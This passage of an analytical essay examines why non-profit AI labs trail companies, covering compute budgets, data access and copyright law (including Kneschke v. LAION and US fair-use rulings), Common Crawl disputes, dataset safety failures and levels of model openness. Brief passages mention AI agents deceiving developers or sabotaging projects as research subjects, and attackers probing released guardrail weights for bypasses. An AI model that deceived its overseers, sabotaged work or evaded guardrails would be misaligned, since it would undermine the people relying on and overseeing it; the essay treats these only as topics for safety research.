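NSF justifies the Ai2 award by pointing out that the cost of powerful models has outgrown university budgets, so academic researchers can't explore some of the most important questions. The White House plan behind the award has the more ambitious goal of having the United States produce the world's leading open models.

Supporters of large public models can point to Davidson's argument. If some methods show their value only at scale, scientists who work only on small models will draw wrong conclusions about large ones. Safety research may have the same problem, since a small model that can't plan an attack or deceive its developers is poorly suited to studying how to prevent either. Researchers who depend on companies for large models can study only what the companies allow.

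Ai2 says its cluster favours effective use and sharing over "raw scale". A company that runs a thousand experiments to build one model keeps the lessons to itself, so its competitors repeat most of the work. If Ai2 publishes its experiments, others can skip them. Methods also improve. Ai2's 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beats the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key tests. This is good evidence that small models are getting better, but it doesn't show that they are catching up with the companies' models, which have also been improving.

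The two sides disagree mainly about how much of what researchers learn from small models holds for large ones. That probably depends on the subject. Olmicro is very well suited to studying how a model picks up facts from its training data, which requires many cheap training runs and complete records, but researchers can't use it to study whether an AI agent will sabotage a week-long project.

At Olmo 3's cost per operation, and with the same share of exploratory work as in Ai2's estimate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $140 million, nearly the whole award. It would use a tenth of the compute that Kaplan gave as the ceiling for most 2026 Claude models. A public model at that ceiling, 10²⁶ operations, would cost around ten times as much. A government could afford that, but it would get the compute without the companies' methods, and the companies would have advanced further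 by the time the model was ready.

Chasing the largest models on budgets like Ai2's is therefore a mistake, and the White House's ambition doesn't match the money behind it. Governments could do more with the supercomputers they already own. If each reserved a machine for a few weeks a year to train one fully open model, large enough for scale-dependent methods to start to become useful, researchers would have something between Olmicro and the companies' secret models. For questions that only the most capable systems can answer, securing researchers access to the companies' models would be cheaper than building a public copy. Like evaluators' access, that access would need protection so that it didn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

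## Access to data

AI labs need data as well as chips. Companies have an advantage over non-profits in almost every kind of data needed to train a language model.

| Data | What a company can do | What a non-profit usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Run its own crawlers and pay publishers for archives | Common Crawl and other free archives |
| Books | Buy and scan them, or license them | Books whose copyright has expired |
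| Code | Use public code and hire programmers to write more | Public code under open licences |
| Human feedback | Pay experts to write and rank answers | Volunteers, or another AI model as the judge |
| Records of real use | Study its own customers' conversations, within its privacy rules | Conversations that people donate |

Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content, twice the yearly value of Ai2's compute award. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The gap in access to data between companies and non-profit labs is narrowest for code, because programmers have published so much of it under licences that allow reuse.

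Human feedback is expensive because people have to produce it specifically for training. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons between pairs of answers for its Llama 2 models in 2023. At an assumed, modest price of $5 each, these would cost $7 million. To avoid this expense, LAION used volunteers for its OpenAssistant project. More than 13,500 of them wrote some 161,000 messages in 35 languages, but it is hard to find volunteers who can correct graduate-level chemistry. Ai2 had OpenAI's GPT-4o rank answers for its Tulu 3 models. This is much cheaper, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

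Records of real use are the hardest data to get. To build the WildChat dataset, Ai2 offered people a free chatbot if they agreed to share their conversations, and collected a million conversations containing about 2.5 million exchanges. In mid-2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 2.5 million every minute and a half. A non-profit without a popular product can't close this gap, and changing copyright law wouldn't help.

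### Europe's two exceptions

Copyright law can limit the use of text and images because a developer has to copy a work to analyse it, and copying normally needs the owner's permission. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* created two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and trends.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
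|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can owners opt out? | No | Yes; for online works, by means such as a machine-readable notice |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | No such protection for the miner |
| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |

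Both articles require lawful access, which includes anything freely available online.

A research organisation's main goal has to be research, or education that involves research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. An organisation can therefore qualify without being non-profit, and non-profit status is not enough if its main goal is something else.

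A company's involvement disqualifies the organisation only if the company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to the results. If a carmaker controls most of the votes in an institute and receives its datasets six months before anyone else, the institute can't use Article 3. The institute probably can use it if the carmaker only donates money, has no vote and downloads the data on the same day as everyone else. The directive's preamble encourages partnerships with companies and lets researchers use their partners' technology.

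The preamble also explains why owners get no compensation under Article 3. Only bodies doing research can use the article, so the lawmakers expected minimal harm to owners. They did not consider a research body that gives its results to the whole AI industry.

Neither article lets anyone publish the copies. LAION avoids this problem by publishing links to images. An archive that distributes the full text of web pages, as Common Crawl does, would need another justification in Europe.

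British law has allowed data mining for non-commercial research since 2014, which is useful to a body like the Alan Turing Institute.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading European case on these exceptions is about a single photograph. In April 2023 the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in LAION's data and asked for their removal. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it held only a database of links and no copies.

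That was true of the finished dataset but not of how LAION had made it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes the process. In the second half of 2021, LAION took web addresses and captions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images. Software then checked whether each caption matched its picture. LAION threw out the poor matches and published the links and captions for the remaining 5.85 billion pairs as LAION-5B. One of the images it had downloaded was a preview of Kneschke's photograph, from a picture agency whose terms prohibited access by automated programs.

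#### The regional court

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the photograph, but that the German law implementing Article 3 allowed this. The court counted compiling a dataset as research because it was a step towards later discoveries. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, regardless of how companies later used it.

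Kneschke argued that an AI company had too much influence over LAION. Two of LAION's members worked for the company, and he produced a 2021 chat in which a co-founder had supposedly agreed to early access to a smaller dataset in return for $5,000. The judges did not decide whether the chat meant that. They said Kneschke had to prove decisive influence, and that two employees and a small payment did not prove it.

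The court did not need to decide whether Article 4 also applied. But it suggested that the agency's ban, written in ordinary English, might well count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret such text.

#### The appeal and the Federal Court

The appeal court gave LAION a broader victory on 10 December 2025. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) explains that both exceptions covered the copying. The agency could opt out on Kneschke's behalf, but its notice was not machine-readable. According to CEPIC's account, Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a notice in late 2021. A publisher with the same notice today might win that point, because any good language model can read a website's terms. The directive's preamble also supports the publisher, since it lists terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of opting out.

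The Federal Court, Germany's top civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Janisch wrote in *Hat die KI wirklich immer Vorfahrt?* that AI had finally reached the court, though only through a case about a database. On 9 September, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The next date appears to be 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would probably add more than a year to the case.

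Kneschke has to defeat both exceptions to win. If he defeated only the Article 4 exception, AI companies would have to respect more opt-outs, but LAION could still rely on its status as a research organisation. If he defeated only the Article 3 exception, LAION would still win this case but would have to respect valid opt-outs in future, like any company.

#### What the other cases suggest

The EU's Court of Justice already has a case about generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. *AI And Copyright* (Hannes Snellman, 2026) reports that he still thought Article 4 generally allows training if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not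 opted out. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) says that Szpunar's reasoning supports opt-outs written in plain language. The council has an obvious interest in that reading, but the directive's preamble makes it plausible.

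In November 2025, a Munich court ruled less favourably for developers in a lawsuit over song lyrics, which the music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI a year earlier. According to headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern, a Bavarian legal database, the court held that the mining exception covers copies made to compile training data, but not the copying that happens when a model memorises a work in training. OpenAI appealed. If the court's view prevails, the exception could protect the compiler of a dataset but not the company that trains a model on it.

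### How fair use treats a non-profit

US copyright law has no specific exception for data mining. A developer who copies works without permission has to rely on fair use, which courts judge by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. The first factor includes whether the use is for "nonprofit educational purposes", so a non-profit starts with a small advantage.

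Three rulings from the same appeals court in New York indicate that non-profit status gives only a small advantage in copyright cases, and that the effect of copies on the market matters more than who made them. In 2014 the court let HathiTrust, a consortium of university libraries, make scanned books searchable. A year later it let Google do much the same for profit. In 2024 it ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit that lent out scans of books. The judges accepted that the lending was non-commercial, but readers could use the free scans instead of buying e-books.

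Federal trial judges decided three important cases on AI training in 2025, all against companies:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a start-up had used a legal publisher's material to train a competing research tool. The judge found that this was not fair use.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge called training on books highly transformative and found it fair, along with scanning books the company had bought. Keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair.
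- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought that in many other cases a flood of machine-written books could damage the market enough to make training unlawful.

Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

Whether a non-profit can claim fair use of copyrighted data depends a good deal on what it releases. If Ai2 copied novels to study how models memorise text and published only its measurements, it would have a strong case. The US Copyright Office said in a 2025 report that non-commercial research of this kind is likely to be fair use when the model can't reproduce the works. If the lab released a model that anyone could use to write novels commercially, its tax status would not reduce the effect on novelists. A lab that gave away the novels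 themselves would be in much the same position as the Internet Archive, a non-profit that lost a copyright case over lending scanned books online.

Non-profit status may matter more for damages. An American court can award $750 or more for each registered work, so unlawfully copying 10,000 books could cost at least $7.5 million. But the court must waive these damages if a non-profit educational institution, library or archive reasonably believed that its copying was fair use. A university easily qualifies. Common Crawl could argue that it is an archive, but the waiver covers making copies and may not cover distributing them. Ai2 and EleutherAI would find it harder than Common Crawl to argue that they qualify.

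Since 2021, university researchers have also been allowed to break the digital locks on e-books and films for data mining, under strict security conditions. An independent lab can't use this rule by itself, which is another reason for it to hire people with university posts.

### The data laundering charge

Andy Baio, a technology writer, popularised the term "AI data laundering" in 2022, after the company Stability AI had released an image generator trained on LAION's data. His complaint was that companies used academic and non-profit researchers to shield themselves from accountability. As an argument, it has four premises:

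1. The law lets non-profits copy works that companies would need permission to copy.
2. Companies pay for this copying or steer it.
3. The same companies train commercial models on the result.
4. Their training thereby escapes claims that owners could have made if the companies had collected the data themselves.

AG Bildkunst, the umbrella group for German image-makers, drew a similar conclusion from the LAION ruling. According to photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026), the group believes the appeal court in effect removed the distinction between commercial and non-commercial mining and provided instructions for getting around copyright. The group wants lawmakers to rewrite both articles.

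#### LAION

The third premise is true of LAION, because developers used its data for Stable Diffusion and, according to photoscala, Midjourney. The second is partly true, because Stability AI lent LAION computing power for the dataset, but no court has found that any company controlled LAION.

Article 3 is more lenient than Article 4, but the appeal court found that both covered LAION's copying, which weakens the first premise. By the court's reasoning, Stability AI could have compiled the same dataset itself in 2021. The difference between the articles will matter more as copyright owners learn to write machine-readable opt-outs.

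The fourth premise is mostly false. LAION-5B contains links to images but no images, so a company that wants to train on it has to download the images itself and needs its own legal basis for copying them. In Europe, the company can't rely on LAION's research exception and has to respect valid opt-outs.

The companies got a great deal of free work from LAION. It had found and checked billions of captioned images, which would have taken a start-up time and money, and it answered the complaints. Image owners who sued LAION could hope for an injunction but not much compensation.

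The directive's test for company influence is based on preferential access, so it can't identify companies that pay for a public dataset. They don't need preferential access because they get everything they wanted on the day of release, along with their competitors. The arrangement is therefore a subsidy from image owners to AI developers, and it may well be unfair to photographers. But calling it "laundering" suggests that the companies received clean legal title, which they never did.

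#### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a harder case because it distributes the text itself. It started in 2007, long before companies trained chatbots on web pages, and for over fifteen years nearly all its money came from the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. So AI companies didn't set it up as a front, though they relied on it heavily. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, according to the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, Common Crawl made up 60 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, a 2020 model.

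On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that, on Reisner's account, could train on subscribers' articles this way. He made three main accusations:

- The archive held articles from behind paywalls. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run a script that hides it. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the script, so it saves the full text.
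- Common Crawl had told publishers that it was removing their articles, but they were still in the archive. Its search tool nevertheless returned "no captures" for some of these sites.
- It had grown close to the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had each given it $250,000 in 2023.

Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that it had lied to publishers. He wrote that the crawler never logs in to websites or uses methods designed to evade restrictions, and that it follows robots.txt, the file that lists what a website's owner doesn't want crawled. He also said that donations from AI companies were a small fraction of the budget and gave them no control. According to Skrenta, the archive's file format can't be edited without breaking the files, so Common Crawl leaves pages it is asked to remove out of later crawls and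 hides them from its public search tools.

Both sides of the paywall dispute can be right about the facts. A crawler that does not run a paywall's script has not broken into the site, but it still collects an article that the publisher meant to sell. Publishers could prevent this by withholding the text until a reader logs in, though they would lose some visibility in search engines.

Skrenta concedes more about removals than the tone of his answer suggests. If a search tool no longer finds a page but anyone with the file can still read it, the page has not been removed in the sense a publisher would understand. Rewriting an archive of many petabytes would be expensive, which is a good reason for delay but not for letting a publisher who checks the search tool conclude that the pages are gone. Skrenta says the "no captures" result reflects how the index works and was never meant to confirm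 a deletion. That may be so, but Common Crawl could have explained this on the results page.

Tobitt reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026, demanding that it stop copying members' protected articles and delete the ones it has. The trade body's lawyers were also considering whether Common Crawl's assurances amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

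*New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the newspapers claim that Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, bypasses paywalls and sells scraped articles to AI firms. Brave charges for what it supplies, so it has revenue to pay damages from and can't point to a non-commercial purpose.

For Common Crawl, the third premise of the laundering charge is true, but the second is weak because AI companies gave their money after most of the copying was done. The fourth may be the opposite of the truth. In *Bartz*, Anthropic's right to train didn't excuse the way it had obtained pirated books. If a court found that Common Crawl had copied paywalled articles unlawfully, a company that took them from the archive might face the same legal problem.

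Recording opt-outs in the dataset itself would be a better remedy than abolishing the research exception, because abolition would hurt universities more than it would hurt companies that can afford licences. A dataset could mark each page or picture whose owner objects to commercial training, and companies would then have no excuse for ignoring the objection. Common Crawl has made a start with a public registry of websites that have opted out, in which one entry covers more than 900 news sites.

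### Building on text with permission

A lab can avoid most of these disputes by using only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. EleutherAI had reason to try this because its first big dataset, the Pile, released in 2020, included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 taken down from the site that hosted it.

In June 2025, EleutherAI and partners including Ai2, Hugging Face and the University of Toronto released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. It contains open-source code, government documents, patents, research papers, old books, wikis and transcripts of openly licensed videos. The team excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use, since it wouldn't be free for everyone. It also left out text written by AI models whose training data was unlicensed.

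Checking licences was a large part of the work. People often repost someone else's article or video under a free licence they had no right to grant, which the team called "license laundering". Software can find the words "Creative Commons" on a page, but it can't tell whether the person who put them there owned the text. The team therefore preferred sources whose labels it could trust, and left out a lot of text that may have been usable.

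It then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. The Comma models were relatively strong on factual knowledge and code but weaker on tests of everyday common sense, probably because patents and government reports seldom describe household tasks such as removing stains.

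This is good evidence that a useful small model doesn't need unlicensed text, but it doesn't establish the same for a large one. By the usual rule of thumb, the larger Comma training run took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, a thirteenth of what Ai2 used for its largest Olmo 3 model. Llama 2 was also two years old when Comma matched it. By then Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than a lab can get by repeating 8 terabytes of openly licensed text.

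Other collections have added to the supply:

- Common Corpus, led by the French start-up Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, much of it from old books and newspapers.
- Harvard's library released nearly a million scanned books, about 242 billion tokens, in June 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft helped pay for the work.
- MixtureVitae, a 2025 dataset from researchers connected with LAION and others, combines permissively licensed text with exercises written by AI models. Small models trained on it did better than ones trained on earlier permissive datasets, especially at mathematics and code.

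MixtureVitae allows machine-written text, which the Common Pile excludes. This text probably explains much of MixtureVitae's improvement over the Common Pile, but it can carry an acceptable licence even if the model that wrote it was trained on unlicensed books. A lab that wants to be able to defend every source has to decide whether to accept such text.

The Swiss team behind Apertus used ordinary web text but dropped sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in early 2025, including pages archived years earlier. Swiss researchers tested the effect of this approach on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Respecting the refusals made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but they did worse at medicine when the big biomedical publishers were missing. The losses could grow if many more sites opt out.

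### Closing websites and paid crawling

Many more websites are opting out of AI crawling. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 14,000 websites used in popular training datasets. In the year to April 2024, sites holding about 5 percent of the text in C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl, blocked AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and best-maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent.

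News sites block crawlers more than other sites do. The marketing firm BuzzStream looked at 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79 percent blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data. Common Crawl's crawler was the most blocked, at 75 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 62 percent. Publishers have a sensible reason to block Common Crawl, because doing so keeps out everyone who uses its archive rather than a single company. This also denies the pages to the linguists and historians who use the archive.

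Crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file, but Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can block them. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and started testing a system that charges them for each page. Under this system, a crawler that requests a page receives a message that payment is required, along with the price, and gets the page only if its operator pays.

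Small fees per page add up quickly in a large web crawl. Common Crawl collects more than 2 billion pages in a typical crawl and runs one nearly every month. If half of those pages cost a tenth of a cent each, every crawl would cost more than $1 million, which would be a minor expense for OpenAI.

Licensing deals also make it harder for non-profit labs to obtain data. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and publishers have little reason to offer a non-profit a discount if the resulting dataset is open to everyone. A lab could ask for a cheaper research licence and promise to keep the text private. It could then train a better model, but outsiders couldn't inspect the data, and allowing that inspection is a large part of what makes labs like Ai2 useful.

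Common Crawl still has years of pages from before the restrictions, which lessens their effect, but those pages are becoming outdated. A model trained on them would know little about recent events beyond what free sites had published, and free sites are not always the most reliable sources.

Some publishers might let researchers crawl their sites if they could exclude companies. A site can easily set different rules for different crawlers, but if anyone can download a research crawler's archive, its operator can't guarantee that only researchers will use it. Restricting the archive to verified researchers would solve this problem, but it would give up the openness that Common Crawl was founded to provide.

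### LAION-5B after its release

Making data public lets outsiders find mistakes, but it limits what the publisher can do about them. In 2021, researchers led by Abeba Birhane warned that LAION's earlier dataset, LAION-400M, contained pornography, racist slurs and images of rape. They could do so only because LAION had published it. LAION released LAION-5B the following year with scores marking images that were probably unsafe, but it left the links to those images in the dataset.

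In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. Viewing such images is illegal, so he searched for them without looking at them. He selected links that LAION had scored as likely to be unsafe, used software to compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and then searched for images similar to the matches. A Canadian child-protection charity helped verify the results. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, of which 1,008 were confirmed externally.

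That is about one confirmed link in every 5.8 million. The failure was still serious, because LAION could have prevented much of it. LAION had downloaded the images to check their captions, and comparing them with the fingerprint lists at that stage would have caught known material. Child-protection groups restrict access to these lists, but LAION later obtained their help.

LAION took both datasets offline as the report came out. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. It had removed 2,236 links, some of them already dead, after comparing the data with lists from Stanford and child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada.

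Withdrawing the dataset did not delete the copies that other people had downloaded, and LAION had no complete list of who they were. Models already trained on the data, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, also retained what they had learned from the images. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, after people had downloaded it millions of times and built thousands of variants.

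Anyone who has the dataset from before the cleaning can compare it with the new version and see which links were removed. LAION wanted people to do this so that they could clean their own copies, but someone looking for illegal images could use the same comparison to find them.

LAION acted because of Thiel's report and the threat of criminal liability. Germany has no charity regulator for an association like LAION that could have ordered it to act. A company with the same links in a private dataset would have faced less pressure, because no outsider could have found them. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in material it gathered for AI training. Amazon removed them before training and reported them to the authorities, which is better than what LAION did in 2022. But it did not reveal where the images had come from, so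 nobody else could check whether they had the same material.

By taking a few precautions, LAION could have kept most of the benefits of publishing. It could have first compared the images with the fingerprint lists, then given the full dataset to a small group of auditors for some months, and asked everyone else to register before downloading. Registration would not have stopped determined users from sharing copies, but in December 2023 LAION could at least have contacted the people who had registered.

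## How much to release under competition

LAION published its whole dataset at once and could not take it back. A lab that builds models can choose between several levels of release. Releasing more lets outsiders check more of the lab's work but leaves the lab with less control.

### What each level lets outsiders check

A good example of the difference is whether the developer trained the model on the test it reports scores for. A model trained on the questions can score highly without being more capable.

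| What the lab releases | How an outsider can look for test questions in the training data |
|---|---|
| A paper | Read the developer's own account of how it filtered them out |
| Hosted access | Compare scores on the published questions with scores on new ones |
| Weights | Also measure how predictable the model finds the test's exact wording |
| Weights and training code | Also run the developer's filter to see what it misses |
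| Weights, code, data and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Also search the data, and see whether scores rose after the model read a match |

Researchers who have only hosted access to a model can get only a hint of whether it was trained on published test questions. Suppose the model answers 80 percent of 500 published questions correctly and 70 percent of 500 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the new questions may be harder.

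A researcher with a model's weights can test whether it was trained on a benchmark's test file by comparing the probability it assigns to the questions in their original order and in shuffled orders. A much higher probability for the original order is good evidence that the file was in the training data, because a model that wasn't trained on the file should not favor that order. This method fails if the training data had the same questions in different words. The training code helps a little because it shows how the developer tried to remove test questions, but it doesn't show how many remained.

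Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's checkpoints and training data to show that paraphrased test questions in the data can inflate a model's apparent progress. A filter that looks for matching strings of words would miss many of these questions. Companies' training data may well have the same problem, but outsiders can't check without access to it.

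Developers call several of these levels "open". James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) thinks releasing the weights alone isn't enough to make a model open. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls this "open distribution", because users can run the model without seeing how it was built. HAI's standard also requires the code and the training data, though it accepts a thorough account of the data that outsiders can audit instead. According to Linåker and colleagues, the Open Source Initiative's definition makes a similar allowance.

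Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives up to 18 points for access to weights, data and methods and for their licences, then rescales the total to 100. Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus score 89, losing points only because their data licences require attribution. OpenAI's o3 scores 6, or one point out of 18.

A promise of full release also needs checking. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, launched six K2 Horizon models. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that the training data came with them. A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the promised training data still missing. In mid-November, Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed the pre-training data among the released material.

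### OpenAI's turn from openness

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote privately to fellow co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He argued that everyone should benefit from the results but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

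Sutskever wanted OpenAI to eventually share less for safety reasons. If unsafe AI turned out to be easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. In the meantime, he supported sharing because openness helped OpenAI compete for recruits.

The first public test of a staged release came with GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a version about a twelfth of that size, citing the risk of fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It never released the full training data. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the largest model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original, and estimated that it would cost about $50,000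 in cloud computing to train. A staged release therefore gives other people time to prepare only until someone else repeats the work.

In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model, and a hosted service made misuse easier to stop. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI withheld even the model's size and a description of its training data, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI's early openness had been a mistake.

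In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. GeekWire notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had stunned Silicon Valley earlier that year with a cheap open-weight model. OpenAI kept its best models closed, including GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 on its index of capabilities and the larger gpt-oss model at about 141.

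The 2016 email makes it hard to argue that OpenAI invented its safety concerns once it had something to sell. Withholding GPT-2's weights also fits the safety explanation, because OpenAI had no product to protect in early 2019 and spammers could have used the weights as easily as competitors could. The secrecy about GPT-4 fits much less well, because criminals have almost no use for its parameter count.

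OpenAI could answer that helping less careful developers catch up is dangerous in itself, as Sutskever argued in 2016. That may be true, but the argument exactly matches the company's commercial interest, and any leading developer could use it to justify any amount of secrecy. Safety probably explains the staged release of GPT-2 and part of the decision to keep later weights private, but competition explains most of the secrecy about methods.

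### Copying and exclusive deals

Like OpenAI, other labs have become more closed. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) observes that the field began open and that all frontier models are now proprietary.

Even companies that publish weights tend to keep back what would help a competitor most. Xing writes that open releases rarely disclose the software pipelines that produce the training data. Companies can also stop publishing weights when their strategy changes. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta gave away its Llama models because wider use would make Llama better. By 2025, according to GeekWire, he was hinting at a retreat from open releases and citing safety. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through hosted access.

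A non-profit with no sales loses little when a company copies its work, and may regard the copying as success, but it still competes for attention. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that users on Hugging Face flock to a new model and soon move on to newer ones, and that 1 percent of models account for 99 percent of downloads. If an open lab falls too far behind, few people may look at its work even if it publishes everything. When Ai2 released Olmo 3, one of its developers wrote that fully open models have to compete on performance and can't just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

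Partners can also ask for exclusivity. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, a year after investing $1 billion in OpenAI. Everyone else could use the model only through the hosted service. Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath gave OpenAI access that no other developer had.

There is less evidence that exclusivity has made Ai2 more closed. Its largest compute award requires full openness, and Google is paying it for a climate tool that anyone can use. Medical work may be harder to keep open. Ai2 expanded a partnership with a cancer institute in August 2026, and a lab that trained a model on such an institute's patient records could not publish them.

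### Labs that chose to release more

Volunteers started EleutherAI in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had made available only through its hosted service a few weeks earlier. A founder, Connor Leahy, had tried to copy GPT-2 as a student the year before and decided against releasing the result. By 2021 he was arguing that large models should be released because safety researchers needed them and well-funded companies already had them. EleutherAI released each of its Pythia models with 154 checkpoints and the training data in the exact order used, rather than releasing only the final weights.

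Ai2's stated policy is "open first", and it calls access to pre-training data a "must have" for understanding how models behave. It was still following this policy at the end of 2026. Ai2 released the Olmicro models with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. For the research agent DR Tulu 2, it published the weights, training software and simulated search environments, but the agent starts from an Alibaba model whose training data is private.

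But Ai2 doesn't always describe its releases as fully open. In October 2026, it announced AstaBrief, an "open-weights" 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations.

LawZero does not appear to have made a comparable commitment to publish everything. At its launch in 2025, Bengio said it would start from openly available models, so it benefits from other developers' openness. He has supported open-source software for most of his career, but argued in 2024 that developers should not decide alone whether to publish a model that might be dangerous. LawZero also has a practical reason to be cautious about publishing a guardrail's weights, because an attacker who has them can test thousands of ways around the guardrail in private.

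### What full openness costs in performance

The table gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. The open-weight and fully open scores come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November 2026 comparison of downloadable models. The closed leader's score, from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, appears to be on the same edition of the index.

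| Model | What the developer releases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Hosted access | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Weights | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Weights | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Weights | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | Weights | 18 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Weights, code, data and checkpoints | 18 |

The November comparison does not include Ai2's Olmo models. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists a score of 13.9 for that model, apparently on an earlier and easier edition of the index.

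The measured gap between fully open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. In early September, before the index changed, 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) put K2 Horizon at 47. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 66. K2 Horizon therefore had about 71 percent of the leader's score in September, but only 28 percent in November. The new edition of the index includes several tests in which models work as agents on long tasks, such as changing real software, and fully open models seem to be much further behind on these.

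Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. Scores may understate the gap, though. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

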